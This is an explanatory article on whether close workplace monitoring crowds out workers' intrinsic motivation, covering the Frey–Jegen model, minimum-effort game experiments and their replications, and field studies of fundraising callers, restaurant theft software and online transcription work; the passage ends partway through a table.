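# Crowding out of intrinsic motivation when work is tightly metered

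## What crowding out means and why metering might cause it

Crowding out of intrinsic motivation happens when rewards, penalties or controls imposed by someone else reduce a person's own willingness to do a task well. For example, an insurance company might use software to count the files a claims clerk closes each hour. Her manager watches the count, and she loses part of her bonus if she misses her weekly target. The count leaves out much of what the company wants from her, such as rechecking a file that seems wrong, writing a letter that a bereaved customer can follow, or returning promptly from lunch. If she closes more files but stops caring about the rest, the software may leave the company worse off.

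Metering is the close and continuous measurement of a worker's activity or output, usually with targets or penalties attached. Chaudhuri (2022), in *Trust in workers key to corporate success*, quotes a New York Times report that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States track the productivity of individual workers, many of them in real time. Such tracking has long been common in blue-collar work, and he describes it spreading to white-collar jobs.

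In economists' terms, the company is the principal, who wants work done, and the clerk is the agent, who does it and can choose how much effort to give. Monitoring lets the principal punish or prevent shirking, and the resulting rise in effort is the discipline effect. Intrinsic motivation is the willingness to do a task well for its own sake or from commitment, without reward or threat. The psychologist Edward Deci defined it more narrowly, as the state of someone who "receives no apparent reward except the activity itself". The wider definition suits paid work better, since the clerk may find claims tedious but still handle them carefully because she feels she owes it to the customers. The hidden cost of control is the effort she would have given freely but withholds because the company chose to control her. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld measured it in a laboratory game published in 2006.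 A spillover is a change in some part of her work that nobody monitors or rewards. It counts as counterproductive work behaviour if she chooses it and it harms the employer or colleagues, as with theft, lateness or deliberate slow work.

The idea came from two separate literatures. The sociologist Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors would destroy some people's wish to give. He had almost no data, and the economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow, reviewing his book, could not see why a higher price would not bring in more blood. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) describes an experiment from about the same time in which Deci paid some college students, but not others, to work on an interesting puzzle. The unpaid students played with it more in a later free period. Reviewers of the many studies that followed disagreed sharply. Two reviews in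 the mid-1990s called the effect largely a myth. In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan responded with a pooled analysis of 97 experimental effects, which found that tangible rewards reliably weakened motivation for interesting tasks. Most of this work concerned rewards. *Historical and pluralist perspectives on motivation crowding theory* (van der Horst, 2020) credits Bruno Frey with bringing the idea into economics in 1992 and with extending it to regulation and monitoring.

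### Discipline and crowding out in one model

Dickinson and Villeval (2004), in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?*, illustrate the discipline effect with a laboratory job in which the principal chooses the probability of an audit. An agent who produces the desired amount earns 100 points. One who produces less but meets a set minimum earns 60 if an audit catches him and 100 otherwise. Reaching the desired amount costs about 20 points of effort on average, while the minimum costs nothing. Shirking saves 20 points and risks losing 40, so a selfish agent does the full job once the chance of an audit reaches one half. Below that he does the minimum, and with no audits he does nothing.

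Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, accepted this reasoning and set a second effect against it: agents may take closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and give less. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, write the two effects into one model. The agent chooses a level of performance $P$, which brings benefits $B$ and costs $C$. Both also depend on $E$, the strength of the external intervention, which here means how tight the metering is. Each further unit of performance adds less benefit than the one before and costs more, so a rational agent stops where the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

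$$B_P(P,E) = C_P(P,E)$$

The subscript stands for a derivative, so $B_P$ is the extra benefit from a little more performance. Tighter metering can shift both sides. Differentiating the condition with respect to $E$ and collecting terms gives the change in the agent's chosen performance, $P^*$:

$$\frac{dP^*}{dE} = \frac{B_{PE} - C_{PE}}{C_{PP} - B_{PP}}$$

The denominator is always positive, because marginal cost rises with performance and marginal benefit falls, so it affects how strongly the agent reacts but not the direction, which depends on the numerator. $C_{PE}$ is the effect of tighter metering on the marginal cost of performing. Discipline makes it negative, because each file the clerk closes spares her some of the expected penalty, which offsets part of the cost of her effort. $B_{PE}$ is the effect of tighter metering on the marginal benefit. In standard agency theory it is zero.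 Frey lets it be negative, when metering crowds motivation out, or positive, when the worker sees the intervention as support and metering crowds motivation in.

Invented numbers show how the sign can be positive or negative. Suppose the clerk's marginal benefit is $14 - P$ and her marginal cost is $4 + P$, where $P$ is files closed per hour. Without a meter she closes 5, and the denominator of the formula is 2. The company then installs the meter, which raises $E$ from 0 to 1.

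| Change in marginal benefit ($B_{PE}$) | Change in marginal cost ($C_{PE}$) | Change in performance | Files per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +1 | 6 |
| −1 | −2 | +0.5 | 5.5 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| −3 | 0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| +1 | −2 | +1.5 | 6.5 |

If the motivational loss is 3 and the disciplinary gain is 2, the clerk closes fewer files than she did unwatched, even though she fears the penalty. A loss of 1 is harder to spot because output still rises, from 5 to 5.5. The manager concludes that the meter works, and he cannot see from the screen that the same discipline without the loss would have produced 6. A rise in metered output therefore does not prove that motivation has survived.

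Frey and Jegen add that crowding out has a limit, since a worker can lose only the motivation she has. If the clerk had just those 3 units to lose, a second, equally large tightening of the meter would cut her marginal cost by another 2 and would not reduce her benefit any further. She would then close 5.5 files instead of 4.5, which is more than she closed at the start. So mild control can lead to less work than either no control or harsh control. For the same reason, the model has no crowding out when the worker had no interest or commitment to begin with. In a 1999 survey of research on incentives in firms, Canice Prendergast thought this was the usual case in employment and found little conclusive evidence of crowding out in workplaces.

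Frey expected crowding out usually to outweigh the disciplining effect of monitoring when principal and agent know each other, but not when their relationship is abstract, as in a competitive market. In his early survey evidence, managers worked fewer hours when their own chief executive monitored them more closely, and longer hours when a parent company did. Dickinson and Villeval doubt that these data can settle the question, because hours are a poor measure of effort, the survey measured monitoring by how regular, specific and formal the evaluation procedure was, and other differences between the firms are hard to exclude. In their own experiment, some agents met a new, anonymous principal each round, while others introduced themselves to a principal and stayed with that person. Most agents worked harder under tighter monitoring in both conditions. The experiment did support a much narrower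 version of Frey's conjecture, since some crowding out appeared among pairs who had met, but only when the principal's earnings rose with the agent's output and the principal monitored more than a selfish calculation would justify.

### Why a meter might weaken motivation

The model assumes the sign of $B_{PE}$. Bénabou and Tirole call this treatment "reduced-form", meaning that it includes an effect on motivation without deriving it from what the worker believes or wants. The model also has only one $P$, so it cannot by itself predict whether the clerk's letters or her punctuality will suffer. That prediction requires an explanation of why motivation falls, and there are several, with different consequences for the parts of the job that nobody checks.

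Deci and Ryan trace the loss of motivation to reduced autonomy. In their self-determination theory, people value being the source of their own actions and feeling competent at them. Frey and Jegen describe how, under outside pressure, the clerk comes to see the meter as the reason she works. She no longer needs her own interest as a reason, so she lets it go. The effect depends on how she experiences the meter. Monitoring is controlling if she feels it as pressure to comply, and informational if she feels it as useful feedback on her work. Informational monitoring can strengthen motivation by making her feel more capable. The same count of closed files could be either, depending on who sees it and what follows from a low number. Since the loss attaches to the activity under control, this account implies duller, less careful claims handling, including the parts the software doesn't measure,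 but gives little reason to expect theft. Frey and Jegen later suggested that lost motivation can spread to other areas of work, and more easily to similar ones, so the customer letters would be at greater risk than the lunch hour.

A worker may also feel insulted and retaliate. Frey's argument rests on a psychological contract, an unwritten understanding of what employer and worker owe each other. In the abstract of a companion article, reprinted in Chrononaut's *Noted without comment* (2009), he says that an employer who credits workers with less morale than they have breaks this contract, and the workers respond by withdrawing their "excess morale". *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (Belot and Schröder, 2013) predicts how workers would retaliate in a job where students sort euro coins at home and the employer checks only their accuracy. Sloppy sorting would cost the students money.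 Stealing coins would gain them money, but it would break the law and a strong social norm. Lateness would cost them almost nothing, so resentful students should return the coins late, while their accuracy stays the same or improves. Belot and Schröder also predict that retaliation will increase with the size of the penalty if students resent the pay they now stand to lose, but will be about the same under small and large penalties if they resent the distrust.

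In Bénabou and Tirole's model, control can reduce motivation through what it reveals, even if the agent doesn't resent it. The principal knows something the agent does not, such as how hard the task is or how well the agent is likely to do it, and chooses a bonus, a penalty or surveillance accordingly. The agent then infers from that choice what the principal knows. Suppose the clerk values solving a difficult file at 10, puts her chance of success at 0.7 and would spend effort worth 6. The attempt is worth 7 − 6 = 1, so she makes it unprompted. The company then starts metering such files and docks her 2 for each one she leaves untouched. She infers that clerks usually fail at them and lowers her estimate to 0.5. An attempt is now worth 5 − 6 = −1, which is still better than losing 2, so she keeps trying. She stops only when the company removes the meter and the penalty, because she still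 holds the lower estimate.

This requires two conditions. The principal must know more than the agent in some respect, and must be more inclined to use the incentive when the news is bad. Bénabou and Tirole think the first condition is more likely to hold in education, health and new occupations than in standardised jobs. An experienced claims clerk, for example, would learn little from a meter. Belot and Schröder use this account to make an unusual prediction about the coin job. Students who decide that the sorting is difficult should put less effort into it, which leaves more time to return the coins punctually. Lateness might therefore fall, while theft should not change.

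Workers might instead learn something about their colleagues from being metered. Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs*, divides workers into those who are always selfish, those who are always fair, and conformists, who are fair only if they believe that most workers in the other two groups are. An employer has seen many workers, so she has a better idea of the mix than they do. If she chooses control, the conformists infer that she has a low opinion of the workforce and become selfish themselves.

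Workers are right to read control this way only if a pessimistic employer gains from controlling and an optimistic one gains from trusting. Suppose that 20 of 100 workers are conformists, and that a fair worker brings the employer 10 with or without control, while a selfish worker brings 4 under control and nothing without it. If the employer knows that 80 per cent of the other 80 workers are fair, 16 are selfish. By trusting, she loses 4 on each of them, or 64 in all, but she keeps the 20 conformists fair and gains 6 on each, or 120, so she trusts. If she knows that only 30 per cent are fair, 56 are selfish, and she would lose 224 to gain the same 120, so she controls. The signal fails if there are too many conformists, because the pessimist would then gain by feigning trust, and if there are too few, because even the optimist would control. Sliwka's mechanism, unlike that of Bénabou and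 Tirole, works for jobs that nobody enjoys. Whether it affects the unmonitored parts of a job depends on which behaviours people think go together. If the students believe that careless sorters also tend to be late and to steal, then checks on sorting may worsen all three, as Belot and Schröder point out. Among the explanations they consider, only this one allows for more theft.

Ellingsen and Johannesson's *Pride and Prejudice* (2008) assumes that people want esteem and that its value depends on whose esteem it is. An agent who is controlled learns something unflattering about the principal and concludes that the principal is "not worth impressing". The model also explains why high pay without conditions and employers with a mission can motivate people. In the claims office, it implies that the clerk will cut back on whatever she did to earn the manager's good opinion, whether or not the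 software counts it. Courtesies that only customers or colleagues notice should continue, because her regard for them has not changed.

### When effort moves and motivation does not

A rival explanation to all of these accounts requires no change in what the worker wants. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job has several parts and the employer pays for only one, a worker will shift effort towards it. The clerk has a fixed number of hours, so once her bonus depends on closed files, spending ten minutes on a careful letter loses her more money than it used to. She writes a curt one, though she may care about the customer as much as before. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract when the employer cannot verify some important part of the work.

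Effort substitution of this kind occurs only where two parts of the job compete for the same time or attention. In the coin job, careful sorting takes longer and could make a student late, but it has no such connection with stealing. Effort substitution and retaliation therefore both predict more lateness, and a researcher who sees only that metered workers arrive late cannot tell which is the cause. If lateness rises while the students spend no more time on the sorting and do it no better, effort substitution does not explain the lateness, because the students have put no extra effort into the metered task.

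## The minimum-effort game: what agents give when they are controlled

An experimenter can rule out effort substitution by giving people only one task. Falk and Kosfeld did this with students in Zurich in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), using a game that other researchers have since repeated and varied.

Two strangers, an agent and a principal, play the game once and never learn each other's identity. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. If the agent gives up $x$ points, the agent keeps $120 - x$ and the principal receives $2x$. Giving stands in for effort at work, because the principal gains more than the agent loses. An agent who cares only about money gives nothing. One who wants both players to finish equal gives 40, which leaves each with 80.

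Before the agent decides, the principal chooses whether to impose a minimum. Falk and Kosfeld set the minimum at 5, 10 or 20 in three treatments, with about 70 pairs in each. Imposing it costs the principal nothing and gives him no extra information, since he sees the final gift either way. The game therefore separates control from the knowledge that a real meter would bring.

If agents care only about how the points end up divided, the principal should always impose the minimum. It forces selfish agents to give something, and an agent who would freely give 20 has no reason to change that amount just because he can no longer give 3.

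Before learning the principal's choice, each agent named two amounts, one to give if left free and one to give under the minimum. Only the amount that matched the principal's choice counted. Falk and Kosfeld could therefore compare the same person's behavior in both cases, although seeing the cases side by side may have encouraged agents to treat them differently.

The results contradicted the simple prediction. The differences below are shown with 95 per cent confidence intervals that Burdin, Halliday and Landini later calculated from the original data (*The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, 2018).

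| Minimum available | Average gift if left free | Average gift under the minimum | Loss from control (95% interval) | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 12.9 (8.5 to 17.4) | 26% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.2) | 29% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 1.3 (−3.1 to 5.7) | 48% |

Setting a minimum of 5 cut the principal's expected earnings from about 50 points to 24. With a minimum of 20, he earned about the same whether or not he imposed it. Control reduced earnings most when the minimum was lowest, much as Frey and Jegen's model predicts for agents who have a limited amount of motivation to lose.

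Agents reacted to control in opposite ways, which the averages don't show. With a minimum of 10, 57 per cent of agents gave less than they would have without it, 25 per cent gave more and the rest gave the same. When Falk and Kosfeld asked agents how they perceived control, most of those who gave less said it showed distrust or limited their freedom to choose.

Falk and Kosfeld tested whether agents gave less because the minimum of 10 looked like a hint about how much to give. They ran a treatment in which the rules fixed the minimum at 10 and the principal had no say. Agents could give anything from 10 to 120, with the same payoffs as when a principal imposed the minimum, but they gave significantly more. The options alone therefore cannot explain why agents gave so little to controlling principals, and the obvious remaining explanation is the principal's decision to control them.

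In another treatment the principal also paid the agent a wage. Economists call it gift exchange when an employer pays more than he has to in the hope that the worker will return the favour. Agents gave more to principals who paid them better, but they still tended to give less when the principal had imposed a minimum.

### Direct and hidden effects

A minimum affects selfish and willing agents differently, and the average mixes the two reactions. To separate them, write $x_F$ for what an agent gives if left free, $x_C$ for what he gives under control and $m$ for the minimum. Then

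$$x_C - x_F = \big[\max(x_F, m) - x_F\big] + \big[x_C - \max(x_F, m)\big]$$

The first bracket is the direct effect, the change that would occur if the minimum raised every smaller gift to $m$ and left the others unchanged. It is never negative. The second bracket is the hidden effect, which includes everything else that changes when the principal chooses control. A negative hidden effect is the hidden cost of control.

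Take an invented case with a minimum of 5 and two types of agent.

| Agent | Gift if free | Gift under the minimum | Direct effect | Hidden effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 20 | 8 | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| Selfish | 0 | 5 | +5 | 0 | +5 |

If a share $w$ of agents are willing, control changes the average gift by

$$5(1-w) - 12w = 5 - 17w$$

This is positive only when $w$ is below 5/17, or about 29 per cent. Doubling the gifts does not change the break-even point. If 20 of 100 agents are willing, the minimum brings in 400 points from the selfish agents and loses 240 from the willing ones. If 40 are willing, it brings in 300 and loses 480.

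The break-even point also depends on how high the minimum is. Suppose the minimum is 10 and the willing agent, who would give 20 points if uncontrolled, gives exactly 10. Each selfish agent also gives 10 instead of nothing, so control raises the total as long as fewer than half the agents are willing. At a minimum of 20, the willing agent can withhold nothing, so control cannot reduce the total. This may partly explain why the loss in Zurich shrank as the minimum rose. Most employers cannot solve the problem by raising the minimum, because they can enforce one only on work that they can verify. An insurer, for example, can require staff to close eight files an hour but would struggle to enforce a minimum level of care.

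### Repeating the game

In *Hidden costs of control* (2012), Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner ran four replications of the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 subjects in all. They usually found hidden costs, with 23 to 45 per cent of agents giving less under the minimum. But these costs rarely outweighed what principals gained from forcing selfish agents to give. Between 57 and 83 per cent of principals imposed the minimum of 10, compared with 29 per cent in the original Zurich study.

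Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors then ran an extension with 228 subjects in which both players received a flat fee and the points were worth no money. Here the hidden costs did outweigh the benefits. A likely reason is that someone who would keep real money can promise a gift of 20, or take offence at a minimum, when neither choice affects his pay. In the invented example, this would raise the share of apparently willing agents past the break-even point. If that is the reason, surveys of how workers would respond to a meter may exaggerate the harm.

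Burdin and colleagues repeated the treatment with a minimum of 10 at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, with 38 pairs. Agents gave 21.2 points on average when left free and 17.5 under the minimum. The 95 per cent interval for the loss runs from −0.7 to 8.2, so the data are compatible both with no loss and with the 5.5-point loss found in Zurich. Thirty-eight agents are too few to settle the net effect, but the experiment did show a hidden effect, since more than 40 per cent of agents gave more than 20 points when free and fewer than 20 per cent did so under control.

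These data also allow a rough break-even calculation with real agents. Sixteen of the 38 gave less with the minimum in place, cutting their gifts from 36.2 points to 18.8 on average. Fourteen gave more, rising from 1.9 to 11.6, and eight did not change. Across all 38, the cuts lowered the average gift by 7.3 points and the increases raised it by 3.6. If agents who reacted always did so by these average amounts, control would raise the average gift only when fewer than about 56 agents cut their gifts for every 100 who raised them. The ratio was 114 per 100 in Amherst and 228 per 100 in Zurich.

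Burdin and colleagues observe that the agents who gave less when controlled gave roughly twice as much when free, in Zurich, in the 2012 repetitions and in Amherst. The studies differed far more in how many agents gave less under control and how many gave more. Those who gave more under a minimum of 10 made up 25 per cent of agents in Zurich and, by Burdin and colleagues' count, 39 to 60 per cent in the 2012 repetitions. So whether control lost money seems to have depended largely on the mix of agents in each study.

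### Punishing distrust or rewarding trust

The gap between what agents give with and without control could arise because they punish control, as the phrase "hidden cost" suggests. It could also arise if they do not mind control but reward a principal who could have imposed it and chose not to.

To tell these apart, Burdin and colleagues had another 53 agents each play in a group of three with a principal and a bystander. The bystander, who was paid a fixed five dollars, decided whether to impose the minimum of 10 on the agent. The principal made no decision and received whatever the agent's gift was worth.

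| Who decided on the minimum | Average gift if left free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 21.2 | 17.5 |
| Bystander | 12.9 | 18.0 |

Agents who faced the minimum gave about the same whether the principal or the bystander had imposed it. But they gave much more when the principal had left them free than when the bystander had. Burdin and colleagues conclude that agents were rewarding trust, and they propose calling this the "hidden benefits of abstaining from control".

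Burdin and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with the treatment in which Falk and Kosfeld fixed the minimum in the rules. If agents never punish distrust, they should have given as much under a minimum the principal chose as under a fixed one, but in Zurich they gave less when the principal chose it. Burdin and colleagues point out that agents under a fixed minimum never had a wider choice to lose, whereas agents facing the bystander knew that they might have been left free. This difference is real, but it doesn't explain why agents gave more under the fixed minimum. The Amherst comparison of free gifts is also fragile, since it compares 38 people with 53 others and only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.044). Agents may well be reacting to both the distrust and the loss of choice.

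If the claims clerk takes care over her letters in return for being trusted, she has to know that the company had the software to meter her and chose not to use it. Burdin and colleagues suggest that principals should keep the power to control without using it, rather than hand it to a neutral outsider such as a consultancy. When a bystander decided whether to impose the minimum, only two of 53 agents gave less under it, but agents who were spared it felt little need to repay the principal.

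The bystander treatment also bears on Deci and Ryan's view that control weakens motivation by reducing autonomy. Agents lost the same options whether a principal or a bystander imposed the minimum, but holding back was common only when the principal imposed it. Agents who scored high on wanting autonomy in a standard psychological questionnaire were also no more likely than others to cut their gifts. Both results are evidence against autonomy as the explanation in the game. They are weaker evidence about jobs, because a student who chooses a single number has little autonomy to lose compared with a clerk whose whole day is metered.

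### Ten rounds, in the laboratory and at home

People who play only once may misjudge the game or act on initial annoyance. In *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) had 440 students in Jena and Konstanz play ten rounds, each with a new partner. About half played in a laboratory, and the others played online from wherever they liked. Agents chose an effort from 1 to 10, and principals could require at least 2 or at least 3. The instructions described the absence of control as a minimum of 1, so the wording did not present any option as the trusting one.

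The new payoffs favoured control more than Falk and Kosfeld's had. Raising effort from 1 to 3 lowers the agent's payoff by 3 points and raises the principal's by 28. The experiment therefore extends the original game rather than directly testing whether its results hold.

| Average effort | No control | Minimum of 2 | Minimum of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 3.46 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| Online | 2.79 | 3.15 | 3.60 |

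Control raised average effort online and made no significant difference in the laboratory, where two opposing effects again nearly cancelled out. In the laboratory, moving from no control to a minimum of 2 had a direct effect of about +0.49 and a hidden effect of −0.44. Online, the direct effect was similar, at +0.53, but the hidden effect was only −0.17.

The hidden effect grew slightly in the second half of the session, when agents had more experience, but it came from a minority of them. In most rounds, 28 per cent of agents in the laboratory and 17 per cent of those online gave less under control, while about half of all agents gave only the minimum at every level of control.

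Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer interpret the difference between the settings as support for Frey's conjecture that control does more harm in close relationships. They call their test weak because laboratory subjects had only seen one another on arrival, and online subjects also had more anonymity and freer surroundings. The two groups differed most in how much they gave without control and hardly at all under a minimum of 3, which fits the idea that agents reward trust. However, the median agent under that minimum gave exactly 3 and could not have given less, so the design had little power to detect punishment.

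Other experiments on closeness have had mixed results. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer describe one by Masella, Meier and Zahn in which control worked about equally well within artificial groups and between them. In another, by Riener and Wiederhold, control crowded out more effort among people who had first played a coordination game together than among people who had worked alone. How principals come to impose a minimum also matters, and agents may accept one that binds both sides or follows a fair procedure.

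Around 70 per cent of principals in the ten-round game chose the strictest minimum, and only 15 per cent left agents free. The strictest minimum earned principals the most, even in the laboratory, where it barely changed average effort. Each extra unit of effort was worth less to the principal than the one before, so principals gained when effort was more even. For example, two agents who choose efforts of 1 and 5 earn their principals 27 points on average, whereas two who both choose 3 earn them 29.

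Laboratory principals nevertheless overestimated how much control would raise effort. They expected each increase in the minimum to add about half a point, but the actual gains were 0.05 and 0.12. They still made this mistake after ten rounds, because each principal saw only the effort that followed his own decision. A principal who always imposes the minimum never learns what agents would have done without it, and neither does a manager who has metered every clerk from her first day.

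FORRT's entry for *The Hidden Costs of Control*, in an online atlas of replications, lists only the 2012 repetitions and records their outcome as "mixed". The hidden cost itself has held up better than that label suggests. Whenever principals themselves decided whether to control, some agents gave less because of it, including when the experiments used real money, took place in different countries or had repeated play. The finding that control leaves the principal worse off overall has not held up. Control clearly did so in Zurich with minimums of 5 and 10, but usually not elsewhere when the stakes were real. To predict the result, an employer would need to know how many of her workers give freely, how much the others would give without a minimum, and how much of the work a minimum can cover.

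## Which workers respond to monitoring: a call centre and an online transcription job

In the minimum-effort game, whether control benefits the principal depends largely on how many agents would have given freely. An employer can roughly estimate that number by checking less and seeing who takes advantage. A company that raised money for charities by telephone did this in 1994, and Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) analysed the results in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*.

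The company's callers earned a base salary and a bonus that grew with the number of pledges they obtained. They received the bonus before any donations arrived, so a caller could earn more by inventing pledges. To discourage this, head office rang back a sample of the donors and deducted any pledge that a donor denied making. A caller with an unusually large number of bad calls could eventually lose the job. Each check cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible.

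Over the previous 60 weeks the company had cut the share of pledges it checked from 25 to 10 per cent at all 16 of its call centres. It now cut the share to 5 per cent at 12 of them. At the other four it resumed checking 25 per cent but told callers and supervisors about only some of the bad calls it found. At one centre it reported none, and at the other three it reported as many as it would have found by checking 2, 5 or 10 per cent. The company assigned these rates at random among the four centres and changed three of them after eight weeks. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. The company could still count false claims accurately, even where callers had begun to get away with them.

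Nagin and colleagues classify a bad call as suspicious if the number was dead or the person who answered denied making a pledge. If the donor had changed her mind, they treat the call as bad luck. On average there were about 2 suspicious calls for every 100 verified pledges. Where callers heard about no bad calls, the ratio was about 3 per 100 higher than under 25 per cent checking. At checking rates between 2 and 10 per cent, the increases were smaller and did not grow steadily as the rate fell.

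The callers who heard about no bad calls reacted quickly. Among the 39 of them who had filled in a survey, the checks found 81 suspicious calls in one week and 124 in the next. Their bad-luck calls fell from 40 to 27 over the same two weeks, so the rise cannot be explained by more donors changing their minds. Callers could also easily notice that the checks had stopped. Nagin and colleagues roughly calculated that a caller who invented four pledges a week under 10 per cent checking would still hear of no bad calls about one week in four. The chance that three such callers would all hear of none in the same week is under 2 per cent, so a short conversation at work could reveal the change.

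### Who cheated when the checks stopped

At the centre with no reported bad calls, 23 of the 39 callers made no more suspicious calls in the second week than in the first. Across the experiment, the median caller made almost no suspicious calls in a typical week, while a caller at the 95th percentile made between about 3 and 10, depending on the week. The honest callers were giving up money, since at the start of the experiment callers with one suspicious call in the audited sample earned about 5 per cent more than similar callers with none.

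Callers answered the survey before they could have noticed any change. It asked whether the company cared about them, took advantage of them and was a good place to work. Nagin and colleagues combined the answers into one score. For every suspicious call they got away with in the first week, callers with a low opinion of the company made 1.6 suspicious calls in the second week, compared with 0.9 for callers with a higher opinion.

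Both figures overstate how much getting away with one false claim encourages another, because habitual cheats make false claims in both weeks. When Nagin and colleagues used only the differences created by the company's changes in reporting, they estimated about 0.7 extra suspicious calls for each one that went unreported. They did not make separate estimates this way for contented and resentful callers. The link with fair treatment is therefore a correlation, and it could run the other way if people who intend to cheat an employer first persuade themselves that it deserves to be cheated.

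In the survey, callers who expected to struggle to find another job made 1.3 suspicious calls for each earlier one they got away with, compared with 0.7 for the rest. If callers were purely calculating, those who expected to struggle should have cheated less, because they had more to lose. Nagin and colleagues infer that a good opinion of the employer restrains people by making cheating feel worse, not by making the job more valuable to them. They tentatively suggest that some callers expected trouble finding work because they knew they had poor self-control.

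A simpler possibility is that the threat of dismissal restrains the people with most to lose, so their behaviour changes most when the threat disappears. *Call Me Educated* (2015) describes a similar pattern where monitoring began instead of stopping. In a randomised trial across 160 villages in Niger, callers telephoned teachers, students and the village chief every week, with no reward or penalty attached. Reading and mathematics scores were 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviations higher in the monitored villages, and the effect was stronger for teachers with the poorest alternatives to teaching. If the same thing happened among the fundraisers, their results are weaker evidence about conscience than Nagin and colleagues suppose.

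The experiment provides strong evidence of deterrence but is a poor test of crowding out, because its design measures the discipline effect almost in isolation. If checks had been suppressing the callers' goodwill, fewer checks might have restored some of it, but the company never told anyone that it was checking less. Callers could discover that they were getting away with more, but not that anybody had decided to trust them. They had also known since joining that head office would check their pledges, so any offence this caused predated the experiment.

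Callers also had little reason to feel committed to the work. They spoke to each stranger only once, had little connection with the charities, earned about what they could get elsewhere and often left soon after starting. Nagin and colleagues acknowledge that high intrinsic motivation is unlikely in such a workplace. One of their more striking results is that so many callers stayed honest anyway.

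### Real work and restaurant theft

Boly (2010), in *On the incentive effects of monitoring*, looked for crowding out in work that people might care about. He objected that most laboratory experiments ask people to choose a number, which nobody has any intrinsic motivation to do well, so he gave his subjects a real task. He ran the experiment first in a laboratory in Montreal and then in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where the subjects did not know they were in an experiment. Two monitoring treatments raised effort in both places, with no significant difference between the two. Higher wages had no effect, which may help explain the monitoring results, since people who do not repay a generous wage with extra effort may have little goodwill for monitoring to destroy.

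Monitoring can also have good side effects on work it doesn't cover. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, followed servers at 392 restaurants in five American chains for about two years, during which the restaurants adopted software called Restaurant Guard. Servers were stealing by, for example, cancelling a sale after pocketing the customer's cash. Each week the software gave managers a list of thefts too blatant to explain away, with the names of the servers involved. The supplier's team installed the software on a schedule unrelated to how much theft each restaurant suffered, so Pierce and colleagues could compare restaurants that had it with others still waiting for it, although the installation dates were not random.

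| Outcome per restaurant | Change after installation |
|---|---|
| Detected theft | −$24 a week (−22%) |
| Total revenue | +$2,975 a week (about +7%) |
| Drink sales | +$927 a week (about +10.5%) |
| Average tip | +0.3 percentage points, from 14.8% |

Weekly detected theft was down $7 in the first month and $48 in the third, but revenue rose by more than a hundred times the average fall in theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that the software may have stopped much theft it was not built to detect, or that servers may have tried to replace their income from stealing with tips, by selling more and serving better. The rise in drink sales fits both explanations, because drinks were the main target of theft and were easy to sell more of. The rise in tips favours the second explanation, at least for part of the gain.

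Most of the improvement came from servers who were already employed. Hourly theft fell by five or six cents whether Pierce and colleagues compared whole restaurants or the same individuals over time. Servers with a record of theft were more likely than others to leave, but they seldom left within two weeks of a report to management, which suggests that they mostly left by choice.

Servers with no detected past thefts worked an average of 2.25 more hours a week after the software arrived, probably because managers gave more shifts to people they now had reason to trust. This gain is almost the reverse of a hidden cost of control. Honest servers lost nothing they valued when stealing became harder, and their managers could now tell them apart from thieves. Tips also mattered because they gave every server a reason to put effort into the unmonitored part of the job, a reason that a claims clerk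 on a fixed salary would not have.

### A control that anyone could get round

To measure the loss of motivation separately from the disciplining effect of monitoring, a researcher needs a control that workers know about but that hardly restrains them, the opposite of the fundraisers' experiment. The economists Holger Herz and Christian Zihlmann designed one for a field experiment published in 2024. They hired 693 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs, and did not tell them that the job was an experiment.

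The job was to extract information from photographs of lacrosse matches. For each picture, workers either entered five pieces of information or marked it unreadable and moved on. The first set of 20 pictures took about seven minutes and paid a dollar, which workers were told they would receive whatever the quality of their work. A worker could have marked all 20 unreadable and still collected the dollar, so anyone who did the job properly had some motive other than money.

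Herz and Zihlmann then offered a second set of 20 pictures for the same pay. About half the workers did it under the same conditions as before. The others were told that a computer would count the pictures they called unreadable, and that they would get nothing if there were more than 8. Only two pictures in each set really were unreadable, so an honest worker was in little danger of reaching the limit. Workers who wanted to avoid the effort could still stay under it by calling every picture readable and typing nonsense.

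The uncontrolled workers got 0.8 fewer pictures right on the second set than on the first, and the controlled workers got 1.5 fewer. The difference of 0.7 pictures is a loss of 5.5 per cent compared with what the controlled workers would probably have scored without the limit.

The employer's own measure would have shown an improvement, because controlled workers reduced the number of readable pictures they skipped by 0.8, against 0.5 in the other group. Every picture is either right, skipped or wrong, so 0.3 fewer skipped and 0.7 fewer right means about one more wrong. Some of those errors were on pictures that workers would previously have skipped, so the employer lost no information. The rest were on pictures that they would have got right. Effort substitution is unlikely to explain these, because transcribing an extra third of a picture should not take enough time to spoil more than twice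 as many others.

#### Motivated workers and hard pictures

Herz and Zihlmann expected the limit to discourage mainly the workers who had been trying. They measured motivation by how long each worker spent on the first set, excluding time in other browser windows, because workers could instead finish quickly and move on to another paid job. The limit cut output by 8.7 per cent among the slower half, through more errors rather than more skipping. It made no significant difference among the faster half.

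Some people work slowly because they find the work difficult rather than because they care about it, so Herz and Zihlmann tried two other measures.

| Measure of motivation in the first set | Loss among motivated workers | Loss among the rest | Is the difference reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent longer than the median worker | 8.7% | Not significant | Yes (p = 0.02) |
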